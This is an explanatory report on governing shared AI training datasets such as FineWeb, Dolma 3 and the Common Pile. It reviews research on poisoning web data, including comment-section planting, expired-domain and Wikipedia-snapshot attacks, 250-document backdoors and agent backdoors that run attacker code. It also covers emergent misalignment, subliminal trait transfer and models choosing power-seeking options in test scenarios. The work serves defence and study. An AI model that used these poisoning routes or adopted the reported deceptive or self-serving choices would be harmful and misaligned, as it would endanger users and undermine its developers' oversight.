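# Governing Shared Public Datasets for AI Training

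## Shared training data and what can go wrong with it

A shared dataset is data that many independent developers use to train AI models. The largest ones hold text for training language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and most of that text comes from the public web. A fault in a shared dataset can carry over to every model trained on it, including models used in products whose makers have never heard of the dataset.

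*Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025) uses the term "data governance" for the laws, standards and social norms that determine what people may, must and must not do with data. For a shared training dataset, the practical questions are who may add to it, who may obtain it, what gets checked before release, and what happens after someone finds a fault. The steward is whoever is responsible for the answers, such as a company, a nonprofit or a few researchers.

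### How a model learns from data

A language model is a network of simple processing units. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds text to the model and has it repeatedly predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token slightly more likely. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The model learns grammar, chemistry, politeness and prejudice in the same way, from the text, without anyone writing them in by hand.

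The resulting base model is good at continuing a text but is not yet much of an assistant. The developer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as sample conversations. Often the developer follows this with rounds of rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Much of the work on the model's intended values, the dispositions and priorities its developer has set out for it, happens at this stage.

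Shared datasets exist for both stages, but the pretraining sets are far bigger. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute, that was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Someone reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need more than 30,000 years to read that much text, so developers check pretraining data with software, and people read samples at most.

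Building a set of this size takes a lot of time and computing power, which is largely why developers share. The documentation of Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a large web dataset, gives lower costs as one reason for publishing it. The other is openness, since companies often release a model without the data behind it, and outsiders then cannot tell why it behaves as it does. Ai2's *Data Governance Resources for Foundation Models* points out that a public dataset also lets outsiders look for faults. Sharing is now routine. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for exchanging models and datasets, listed about 1.13 million datasets in 2026, most of them tiny compared with FineWeb.

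### How a public dataset is made

Most large text datasets start from web pages saved by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that runs a crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the August crawl collected 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains in two weeks. The crawler had not visited about 0.7 billion of the addresses before. Anyone can download the whole crawl. Other datasets start from donations (volunteers read sentences aloud for Mozilla's Common Voice, a speech dataset) or from files that governments, libraries and publishers release in bulk.

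Filtering removes nearly all of a raw web crawl. The Olmo 3 team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. Simple rules removed spam and adult sites, pages of the wrong length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion, less than 4% of the original documents. The team then sorted the remaining documents by topic and quality score, dropped those with low scores, and repeated some of the best up to seven times in the final mix.

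These filters catch junk but do little against a fluent, well-formatted page written to do harm. If such a page received a high quality score, the last step could duplicate it.

The next step is to package and publish the dataset. Each item in FineWeb includes its text, the web address it came from, the date of the crawl and a few automatic annotations. The makers attach a licence, upload the files, and release new versions as they add crawls or find bugs. In one early update, they reprocessed eleven crawls because of an error in the step that removes duplicates.

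Three open text datasets show the range in size and in method:

- FineWeb is filtered web text and nothing else. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, in *The FineWeb Datasets*, introduced it in 2024 with 15 trillion tokens from 96 crawls, and it has since grown to more than 18.5 trillion.
- Dolma 3, the dataset behind Olmo 3, is a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens, from which the team drew its 5.9-trillion-token training mix. About three quarters of the mix is web text. Academic papers, computer code, mathematics pages and encyclopaedia articles make up the rest.
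- The Common Pile holds eight terabytes of text in the public domain or under open licences. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, assembled it from 30 sources, among them patents, court decisions, parliamentary debates, old books and wikis.

Once a dataset is published, people start to copy and remix it. Kandpal and colleagues filtered and reweighted the Common Pile to train their own models, and released that version as a separate dataset under another name. *Gaperon* (2025) describes French and English models whose developers used the web portion of one public dataset for English and refiltered another for French, cutting the French part from 5.8 trillion tokens to 822 billion. Developers also reuse tools. The team behind *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) made its own selection from Common Crawl with the software library that Hugging Face had used to build FineWeb.

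Some of these chains are long. Dolma 3 includes a small set of papers from arXiv, a website where scientists post their work. The Olmo team took this set, which ends in April 2023, from a dataset called Proof-Pile-2, whose makers had taken it from another dataset, RedPajama. If someone had damaged RedPajama's copy in 2023, the damage could have passed through two repackagings into a model released at the end of 2025. The Olmo team also used those papers more than once, so 21.4 billion tokens in the pool became 50.8 billion in the mix.

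A few datasets link to content instead of including it. The large image collections from LAION, a German nonprofit, are lists of web addresses with captions, and users must download the pictures themselves. Two developers who use the same list a year apart may train on different pictures, because whoever controls an address can change what it serves.

Nobody can say how many downstream models a popular shared dataset has, meaning models trained wholly or partly on it. Penedo and colleagues observed that the makers of Llama 3 and Mixtral, two leading open models of the time, had not published their pretraining data. The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon had all trained on Common Crawl's archives, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Common Crawl said several claims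 in The Atlantic's article were false, in particular the accusation that it had lied to publishers. Outsiders mostly learn about such use from journalists or the developers.

### Three dangers

Data poisoning means deliberately placing content in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Suppose an attacker publishes web pages on which a particular odd phrase always comes before insecure code, a crawler collects the pages, and a developer trains a model on them. The model writes secure code until a user's request contains the phrase, and then it writes insecure code. Behaviour like this, learned in training and dormant until a trigger appears, is called a backdoor. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) note in *OPEN-1B* that a few data points can be enough to add a backdoor.

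Value-distorting content shifts a model's general dispositions away from the intended values, whether or not anyone planned it. For example, a crawl might collect thousands of forum threads in which people swap tips for cheating customers and congratulate each other on the results. The posters weren't thinking about AI, but a model that learns from the threads may still come to treat cheating as more ordinary than its developer would like. According to FineWeb's documentation, a significant number of toxic or harmful documents remain in the dataset, and biases common on the web may carry over into it.

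Even accurate data can cause harm if someone misuses it. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, give the example of a malicious actor who trains a model on specialised data to make it useful for designing biological weapons or for cyberattacks. With health records, the more familiar worry is that someone will work out which record belongs to which person.

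### Write control and read control

Two kinds of rules are relevant to these dangers: write control, which covers who can add to or change a dataset, and read control, which covers who can obtain or use it.

| Danger | Can write control help? | Can read control help? |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Yes, if it reaches the original sources and not only the finished files | Hardly: the attacker does not need a copy of the dataset |
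| Value-distorting content | In part: a steward can leave out whole sources, but ordinary sources carry some of it too | No |
| Misuse | Only by keeping hazardous material out from the start | Yes, until a copy escapes |

The condition in the first row matters most for web data. Hugging Face can stop strangers from altering FineWeb's files, but it doesn't control the millions of websites the text came from. Anyone who can publish a web page may be able to add text to a dataset made by crawling. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 files from its July 2026 crawl that website owners had put up for language models to read, and found that a few contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack a model that reads them. These injections target models in use rather than models in training, but they entered the archive the same way poisoned training data would.

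Choosing sources one by one gives a steward more control, though less than it may seem. To check for copyright problems, Kandpal and colleagues reviewed the thousand largest web domains in their openly licensed web text by hand, picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels individually, and dropped several sources whose licence information they did not trust. Their dataset, the Common Pile, also includes wikis, question-and-answer sites and comments on software projects, where members of the public can post, and a valid licence does not show that the person posting was honest.

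Read control may make poisoning harder to detect, because fewer people can open the dataset and notice that something in it is wrong.

### Why released data is hard to control

Hausenloy and colleagues trace the difficulty to basic properties of data. Data is non-rival, meaning that one developer's use leaves just as much for others. It is often non-excludable, because once it is online, it is very hard to keep any particular person from getting it. Copies cost next to nothing and are as good as the original. Data is also easy to hide. Training a large model takes a building full of chips, which a regulator can find and count, but all of FineWeb takes up about 50 terabytes and would fit on a handful of hard drives.

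These properties also make shared datasets useful. A thousand laboratories can use FineWeb without interfering with one another, and none of them needs permission.

A steward who corrects a dataset corrects only one copy of it. In January 2025 Hugging Face removed certain domains from FineWeb after a legal demand, but the documentation for later versions still lists the earlier ones as available. The Pile, an older collection and in some ways the model for the Common Pile, drew takedown notices under American copyright law. Kandpal and colleagues mention those notices in a paper that also reports the scores of a model they trained on the Pile for comparison. Nothing suggests they did anything improper. Copies of the dataset still existed, as they would have if the complaint had concerned a backdoor.

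Models add a further layer. Deleting a file does nothing to the weights of a model that has already learned from it.

### Biobanks as a comparison

Some institutions have long shared data without giving up control of it in this way. A biobank, for example, stores biological samples, such as blood or DNA, for research, together with health information about the people who gave them. UK Biobank, one of the largest, holds samples and records from about half a million volunteers. Researchers apply for the data, and the biobank conducts an access review to decide whether they may use it for a stated purpose and on stated terms. Biobanks have worked like this for more than a decade, so there is a record of how such controls perform over time, but there is no comparable record for AI training data. The biobank record includes a serious failure at UK Biobank in 2026.

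The comparison is limited because biobanks and web datasets get their contents differently. A biobank collects records from participants it knows. Its staff take the samples and measurements, or a health service supplies the medical history, so a stranger who wanted to plant false records would have to enrol as a volunteer or get past the staff. A biobank mainly has to protect confidentiality, so most of its rules govern who can read the records. The makers of a web dataset take text from strangers, usually without their knowledge, and then usually let anyone copy it. Biobank experience is therefore directly relevant to misuse but much less informative about poisoning, because biobanks have seldom had to worry about who adds records.

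Controlled access produces a record of who has the data, which would be useful for AI training datasets too. A biobank that discovers a faulty batch of records can write to the research teams it approved, because it has a list of their names and purposes. The publishers of a freely downloadable dataset have no such list, so they have to rely on a notice on its web page.

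## How poisoned content enters public datasets and how little is needed

Researchers have described several ways an attacker can plant content in the sources of a web dataset. They have also trained models on deliberately poisoned data to find out how much is needed to do damage.

### Changed addresses and timed edits

Two of the routes go back to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, a 2023 paper by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues.

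One attack targets datasets that are lists of web addresses, such as LAION's image collections. When a domain registration lapses, anyone can buy the name and serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the collection afterwards. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, repeats an estimate that about $60 would be enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. A steward can largely prevent this by publishing a digital fingerprint of each file next to its address, so that downloaders can discard any that no longer match.

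The other route is to time a false edit to Wikipedia so that it gets copied before anyone removes it. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but dataset makers mostly use snapshots, complete copies of the site that Wikipedia publishes on a regular schedule. A false edit made just before a snapshot can stay in that copy for good, even if a volunteer deletes it from the live page minutes later.

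Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens in this way. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) put this at about 0.27% of Dolma, the predecessor of Dolma 3, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The 0.27% figure looks high for a current dataset, because it implies that Wikipedia supplies about 4% of the text, while Wikipedia articles make up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. If those articles are of average length, 6.5% of them would be about 0.004% of the dataset. In a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens, that is still some 400 million tokens, far more than the experiments below suggest an attacker needs.

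### Why comments get in and adverts don't

Both of these routes depend on knowing in advance that a particular source will be in the dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies a route that does not. Many websites let outsiders add text to their pages, most obviously in comment sections. Automated accounts have long used these to push messages at human readers, and an attacker can use the same method to plant text for crawlers to collect.

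Planted text can get lost at several points between the web page and the training set. The team's method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that it gets all the way through, by multiplying three probabilities:

P(included) = P(the page takes comments) × P(the comment survives text extraction) × P(the page survives filtering)

For the first, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive of late 2025 and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the real comments in saved copies of such pages with their own, which averaged about 38 words, without posting anything on live websites. The extraction tool used for Dolma 3, which strips menus and other clutter from a page, kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The researchers then applied Dolma 3's filters. General rules about length, symbols and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, the language filter passed 40.4% of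 those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of the remainder, so 5.5% of the pages passed all three.

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

So about one attempt in 740 would succeed. To get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset (a number explained below), an attacker picking pages at random would have to try roughly 190,000. Most of those attempts would end immediately because the page has no comments, and only about 6,300 would involve posting anything. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need between 100,000 and a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

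The filters remove most of the pages, but largely for reasons unrelated to the planted text. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, and the rate for doctored pages was not significantly different. The filters score a page as a whole, so a short comment under a long, well-written article gets through because of the article's quality. This also limits how much an attacker can gain by improving the comment. When the researchers had a language model revise the planted text over several rounds, with feedback on what had got through, survival did not rise significantly.

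Adverts fail as a way to get poisoned text into a dataset because their text isn't extracted with the page. An advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of sites whose owners never see the advert beforehand, but Common Crawl saves each page as the server first sends it. At that point, an automated advert is an empty box with a script that will fill it later in the reader's browser. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts among more than a million advert slots on 330,567 archived pages. They also reloaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, as some crawlers do. Most slots then filled, but usually inside a sealed frame whose contents don't become part of the page's text. A few slots contained readable text, none of it written by an advertiser.

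The estimated 0.13% chance of inclusion is probably too high for an attacker who picks pages at random. The 3.4% counts pages that show comments, many of which don't let strangers post. In the paper's breakdown by platform, only about 23% of the pages with comments allowed posting without an account. If an attacker could use only those, the chance of inclusion would fall to about 0.03%. Spam filters and moderators, which the researchers could not observe from saved pages, would lower it further. The estimate also leaves out the chance that the crawler never returns after the comment appears, because the sample consists of pages it had already reached. The filtering figures come from a single set of filters, and another developer's could be stricter or looser.

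### The 250-document result

Until 2025, researchers usually measured poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, Zhang, Rando and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data. If an attack needs a fixed share like this, large datasets are fairly safe, because 0.1% of several trillion tokens is more text than most attackers could get onto the web.

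In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested the assumption. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (also called weights). They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set.

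The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared in the input. The team chose this behaviour partly because it can be measured in a base model, without fine-tuning.

To check whether dataset size mattered apart from model size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained every combination three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models. Then they had the models continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict and is very high for gibberish. Text was already visibly damaged when perplexity rose by 50.

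With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, and without the trigger the models wrote normally. The backdoor worked in the 13-billion-parameter model even though it had seen more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest one. With 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor did not work in any of the models.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. Their share of the dataset is 420,000 divided by its size in tokens, so it halves each time the dataset doubles. An attacker who needed a fixed share would instead have to write twice as much poisoned text with each doubling.

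| Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 40 billion (2 billion) | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 140 billion (7 billion) | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 260 billion (13 billion) | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| 5.9 trillion (Olmo 3's training mix) | 0.000007% | 3.5 million |

The last row is an extrapolation, since the study did not go beyond 260 billion tokens. If the pattern holds at that scale, making a dataset bigger does not protect it from poisoning. Growth may even help an attacker, because a larger dataset draws on more websites where poisoned content can be planted.

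Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may cancel out the dilution and explain why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Another plausible reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it gives the model little chance to unlearn the association.

The same pattern appeared in other settings. When the team taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German at a trigger, success depended on the number of poisoned examples. They also used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to that attack's success.

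According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the main obstacle for attackers is getting chosen text into a developer's training set, not the number of documents, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. The HALFLIFE estimate therefore matters as much as the 250-document figure.

### Does the number hold for worse behaviour?

Gibberish is a nuisance, but a backdoor could do much worse. Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of behaviours and said they did not know whether more complex ones would take more data. Anthropic noted that earlier work had found it harder to plant insecure code or get around a model's safety training.

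The gibberish documents are also unusually easy to neutralize. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of poison. Only 1.2% of the gibberish samples survived rewriting with their trigger intact. When the poison was a fluent claim that one company is better than another, the claim survived in 65.3% of documents.

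*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a far more dangerous behaviour in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing, which would in effect give the attacker control of the user's machine. The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on FineWeb text mixed with the poison, then turned them into agents using only clean data.

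The attack worked at a poison share of 0.1%, but its success rate varied with the trigger. One version used a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, such as a company's name in a file path. With this trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, and about half the time on a single try. Another version used a rare string that the attacker has to insert into something the agent reads, and the agent then ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 10.5% of the prompts.

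With 250 documents, however, the backdoor never fired in five runs across all three model sizes. With 2,500 documents, the largest model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts (again counting a prompt if any of 32 tries succeeded), and the smaller models did so on 0.1% or fewer.

This comparison is a little unfair to the earlier result, because Hu and colleagues used shorter documents. Judging by their reported counts and shares, the documents averaged around 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them hold about as much text as 250 of Souly's. But even with equal amounts of text, the poisoning barely produced the dangerous behaviour. The figure of 250 therefore applies to gibberish and perhaps to other simple behaviours.

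It is less clear whether dangerous behaviours also need a fixed, though larger, number of documents. Hu and colleagues tried 50,000 documents with the rare-string trigger at each model size, giving the larger models more clean text. The final success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from smallest model to largest, which fit neither a fixed-count rule nor a fixed-share rule. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the team's repeated runs at 0.1% varied widely (from 24% to 84% for the middle model with the natural trigger), so chance could explain much of the pattern.

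### Does a backdoor survive later training?

Fine-tuning and training on human preferences normally use data that developers have chosen themselves, so these later stages might remove the effects of poisoning. Souly and colleagues did not test this, but they found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

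Other evidence is mixed. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, summarises a study by Zhang and colleagues in which 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning and preference training. These were meant to make the model produce gibberish on command, favour one product over another, or leak the instructions it had been given. The fourth, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not persist as strongly.

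Hu and colleagues saw almost no decline in the success rate with further training. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the natural trigger, it was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after a final round of training on command-line tasks.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite outcome. The researchers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, using examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and then ran preference training on clean data. This switched off the backdoor in models of three sizes, and prompts with and without the trigger then had overlapping scores.

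Both teams drew their preference data from the same public collection of human judgements about harmless answers, so the data alone can't explain the difference. The difference may come partly from what the backdoors did. This kind of preference training teaches a model how to respond to harmful requests, which is what the second backdoor interfered with. It doesn't teach the model which commands to run on a computer. Zhang and colleagues' results also fit this pattern, since the attack that faded was the one that safety training directly opposes. If this is right, later training mostly repairs the behaviours it covers, and an attacker would have more success targeting one it doesn't cover. No experiment has yet tested this by comparing the two kinds of backdoor under the same training.

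Poison without a trigger may be less persistent. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company in a pair, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often a model gave the favourable statement a higher probability than the same statement with the names swapped. A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters did so 52.5% of the time, close to chance. Poisoning just 0.001% of the tokens raised this to 63.7%. After fine-tuning on clean data, the figure was 53.6% for the poisoned model and 51.3% for the clean one, so most of the effect had gone.

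The two 2026 pretraining studies also differ on the effect of model size. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept less of the poison's effect after fine-tuning (under 15% in the two largest, against about 40% in the smallest). In Hu and colleagues' main experiments, larger models were easier to attack, possibly because they retain rare associations better. All of these models are tiny compared with commercial ones, so extending either trend to commercial models would be rash.

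### Medical misinformation and the tests that missed it

An attacker may also want a model to be wrong about something in ordinary use, without a trigger. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, a team led by the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann at NYU Langone tested this by replacing some of the text in The Pile, the older public dataset mentioned earlier, with false medical articles written by AI.

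In one experiment, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that this took about 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that at this level of poisoning, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. The researchers estimated that the same attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100 to generate.

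That estimate increases both the dataset and the number of articles twentyfold, so it assumes that the attacker needs a constant share of the data. If Souly and colleagues' finding applied to false beliefs as well as to triggers, 2,000 articles might be enough for the larger model too. But it may well not apply, because nothing in the clean data contradicts what a model learns about a trigger phrase, while many true claims about vaccines contradict a false one. A bigger dataset will contain more of those true claims.

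The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. These tests consist largely of exam-style questions from across medicine, and the misinformation concerned only a few topics, so a model that had absorbed it would lose few marks. Most of the questions are also multiple choice, so the results may not show what the model would write if a patient asked an open question.

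Other studies have also found that benchmarks can miss poisoning. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about the same on three medical benchmarks whether they were fine-tuned on clean or poisoned data. Hu and colleagues' backdoored agents matched clean ones on general knowledge and command-line tasks. A backdoor is even harder to detect with a benchmark than a false belief, because the test questions would have to contain the trigger.

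The NYU team had more success checking individual answers against a structured database of medical facts, which caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. This method works for a field with an agreed body of facts, but it would not help much with a rigged product comparison or an agent that runs the wrong command.

### Experiments and real attacks

None of these experiments attacked a dataset that other people use. The NYU team poisoned its own copy of The Pile, Hu and colleagues did the same with FineWeb text, and Graf and colleagues edited saved web pages. Souly and colleagues say in their ethics statement that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Together, the studies make a strong case that some models will learn from planted text once it is in the training data, and a reasonable case that planted text can get there. They did not test both steps together on the live web,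 where moderators, spam filters and the crawler's schedule would all affect the result.

To confirm that a poisoning attack succeeded, an investigator would have to show that a developer trained a model on the hostile text and that the model's behaviour changed as a result. The prompt injections that Common Crawl found in its July 2026 archive show only that people write text for AI systems and that crawlers collect it. Outsiders can rarely confirm an attack on a commercial model whose training data is secret. The developer might also miss it if benchmark scores look normal and nobody has typed the trigger. The number of publicly confirmed cases is therefore a poor guide to how many attacks have been attempted or have succeeded.

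Attackers can also hide instructions in the material a model reads while in use, which is easier than poisoning its training data. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026), a paper on the safe use of these models in hospitals, argues that this is often the more pressing risk for tools that read documents or act as agents. An attacker can find out within minutes whether hidden instructions work, but someone who poisons pretraining data may wait months for a model to be released, and the developer may have filtered out every poisoned page.

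## How training data can shift a model's values

The backdoors described above need a trigger, but value-distorting content does not.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means at odds with the intended values.

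*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a control that the team also ran. The training answers contained the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The resulting model behaved normally on the standard test questions, so the code alone doesn't explain the change. The original model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give insecure code to a user who trusts it.

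Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also produced it by training models on bad advice in eight other subjects. A model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. The researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern they labelled a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed the misbehaviour. On this account, the model learns about villainous characters from its pretraining text, and fine-tuning on bad answers makes the assistant behave more like them.

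*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested whether web texts such as villain stories can make a model misaligned. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to open questions were then misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice. The researchers then searched a million web documents from Dolma 3 for those that most strongly activated the harmful patterns in the models, and found stories about villains, accounts of domination and many sarcastic blog posts. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents, tidied up and presented as answers, produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and about a third of all answers in that run were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that a language model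 wrote from the same documents produced up to 10.8% misaligned answers, and few answers were incoherent.

The forum threads about cheating customers mentioned earlier may therefore do less harm than one would fear, while a shared fine-tuning dataset written by a language model may do more. But these experiments all used fine-tuning. The direct test would be to add or remove documents like the forum threads during pretraining, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford.

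Later training removes most of the effect, at least on the surface. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 good examples to suppress it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned when they asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the original training data.

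Mixing good and bad data in one dataset worked less well. With 20% insecure code, the model passed the ordinary tests but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time in the Python format. This is the more worrying result for a shared dataset, because its harmful items are always mixed with harmless ones, though they would normally make up far less than 20% of the data.

The size of the effect also depends on details that have little to do with values. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), changing the format of the training data from advice to coding, or the reverse, sharply lowered the rate of misaligned answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes much of the apparent speed of correcting misaligned models to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned again after correcting them.

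### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that, unlike insecure code, contains nothing a careful reader could object to. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love owls and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers, and fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student then names the owl as its favourite animal more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

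*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers ends up with a similar shift. Because the student is a copy of the teacher, the shift has the same effect in both, so the student also comes to love owls. In a different model, the same numbers would produce some other shift or none.

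This matters for shared datasets because they increasingly contain text written by models, and the developers who train on that text mostly train models other than the ones that wrote it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared students with controls that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of the students preferred the chosen animal more than any control did, and the median rise among those students was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student came from different model families, 14% did, with a median rise of 2.5 points. So the trait can pass between different models, but weakly. The paper also cites two studies in which preferences passed between families through ordinary prose, which can contain hints that lists of numbers cannot.

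Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the top of the conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when those instructions matched the ones used in training, and in 12.9% when the researchers left them out, compared with 8.9% before any training. Tang and colleagues did get the effect while training all the weights, though in a model with only 160 million parameters. Calling the effect an artifact therefore looks too strong, but a preference that mostly vanishes when the instructions change is a modest threat.

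All these students acquired their traits through fine-tuning or similar training on a teacher's output, not through pretraining. Whether later training on other data would remove such a trait is still unknown. Screening the content is unlikely to help, since the trait isn't visible in it. Rewording the content is unreliable. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that paraphrased data still passed on traits in many set-ups. A steward can do more by recording which model wrote each item, so that developers who use the same model know to be careful.

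### What models read about AI

The most direct evidence about pretraining comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for which Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models from scratch. They suspected that a model trained on many accounts of AI systems deceiving people and seizing power would behave that way when told that it is an AI.

The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they removed text that mentioned AI, which was about 9% of the data. For the remaining two, they added synthetic articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and chooses either well or badly. These made up about 1% of the tokens.

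They then gave each model thousands of scenarios, each with two options. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning. The researchers had based the added documents on the scenarios in the first column, so the second column is the fairer test.

| Training data | Scenarios behind the added documents | Other scenarios |
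|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The good examples often show an AI considering a harmful option and rejecting it, and training data with no text about AI contains no examples of that. The bad examples made little difference, probably in part because ordinary web text already contains so many.

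The benefit of the good examples persisted after all four models went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. When the researchers then told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with the good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The harm from the bad examples was less durable. The model that had them ended up better than the ordinary one, although some versions that got them only late in training stayed worse.

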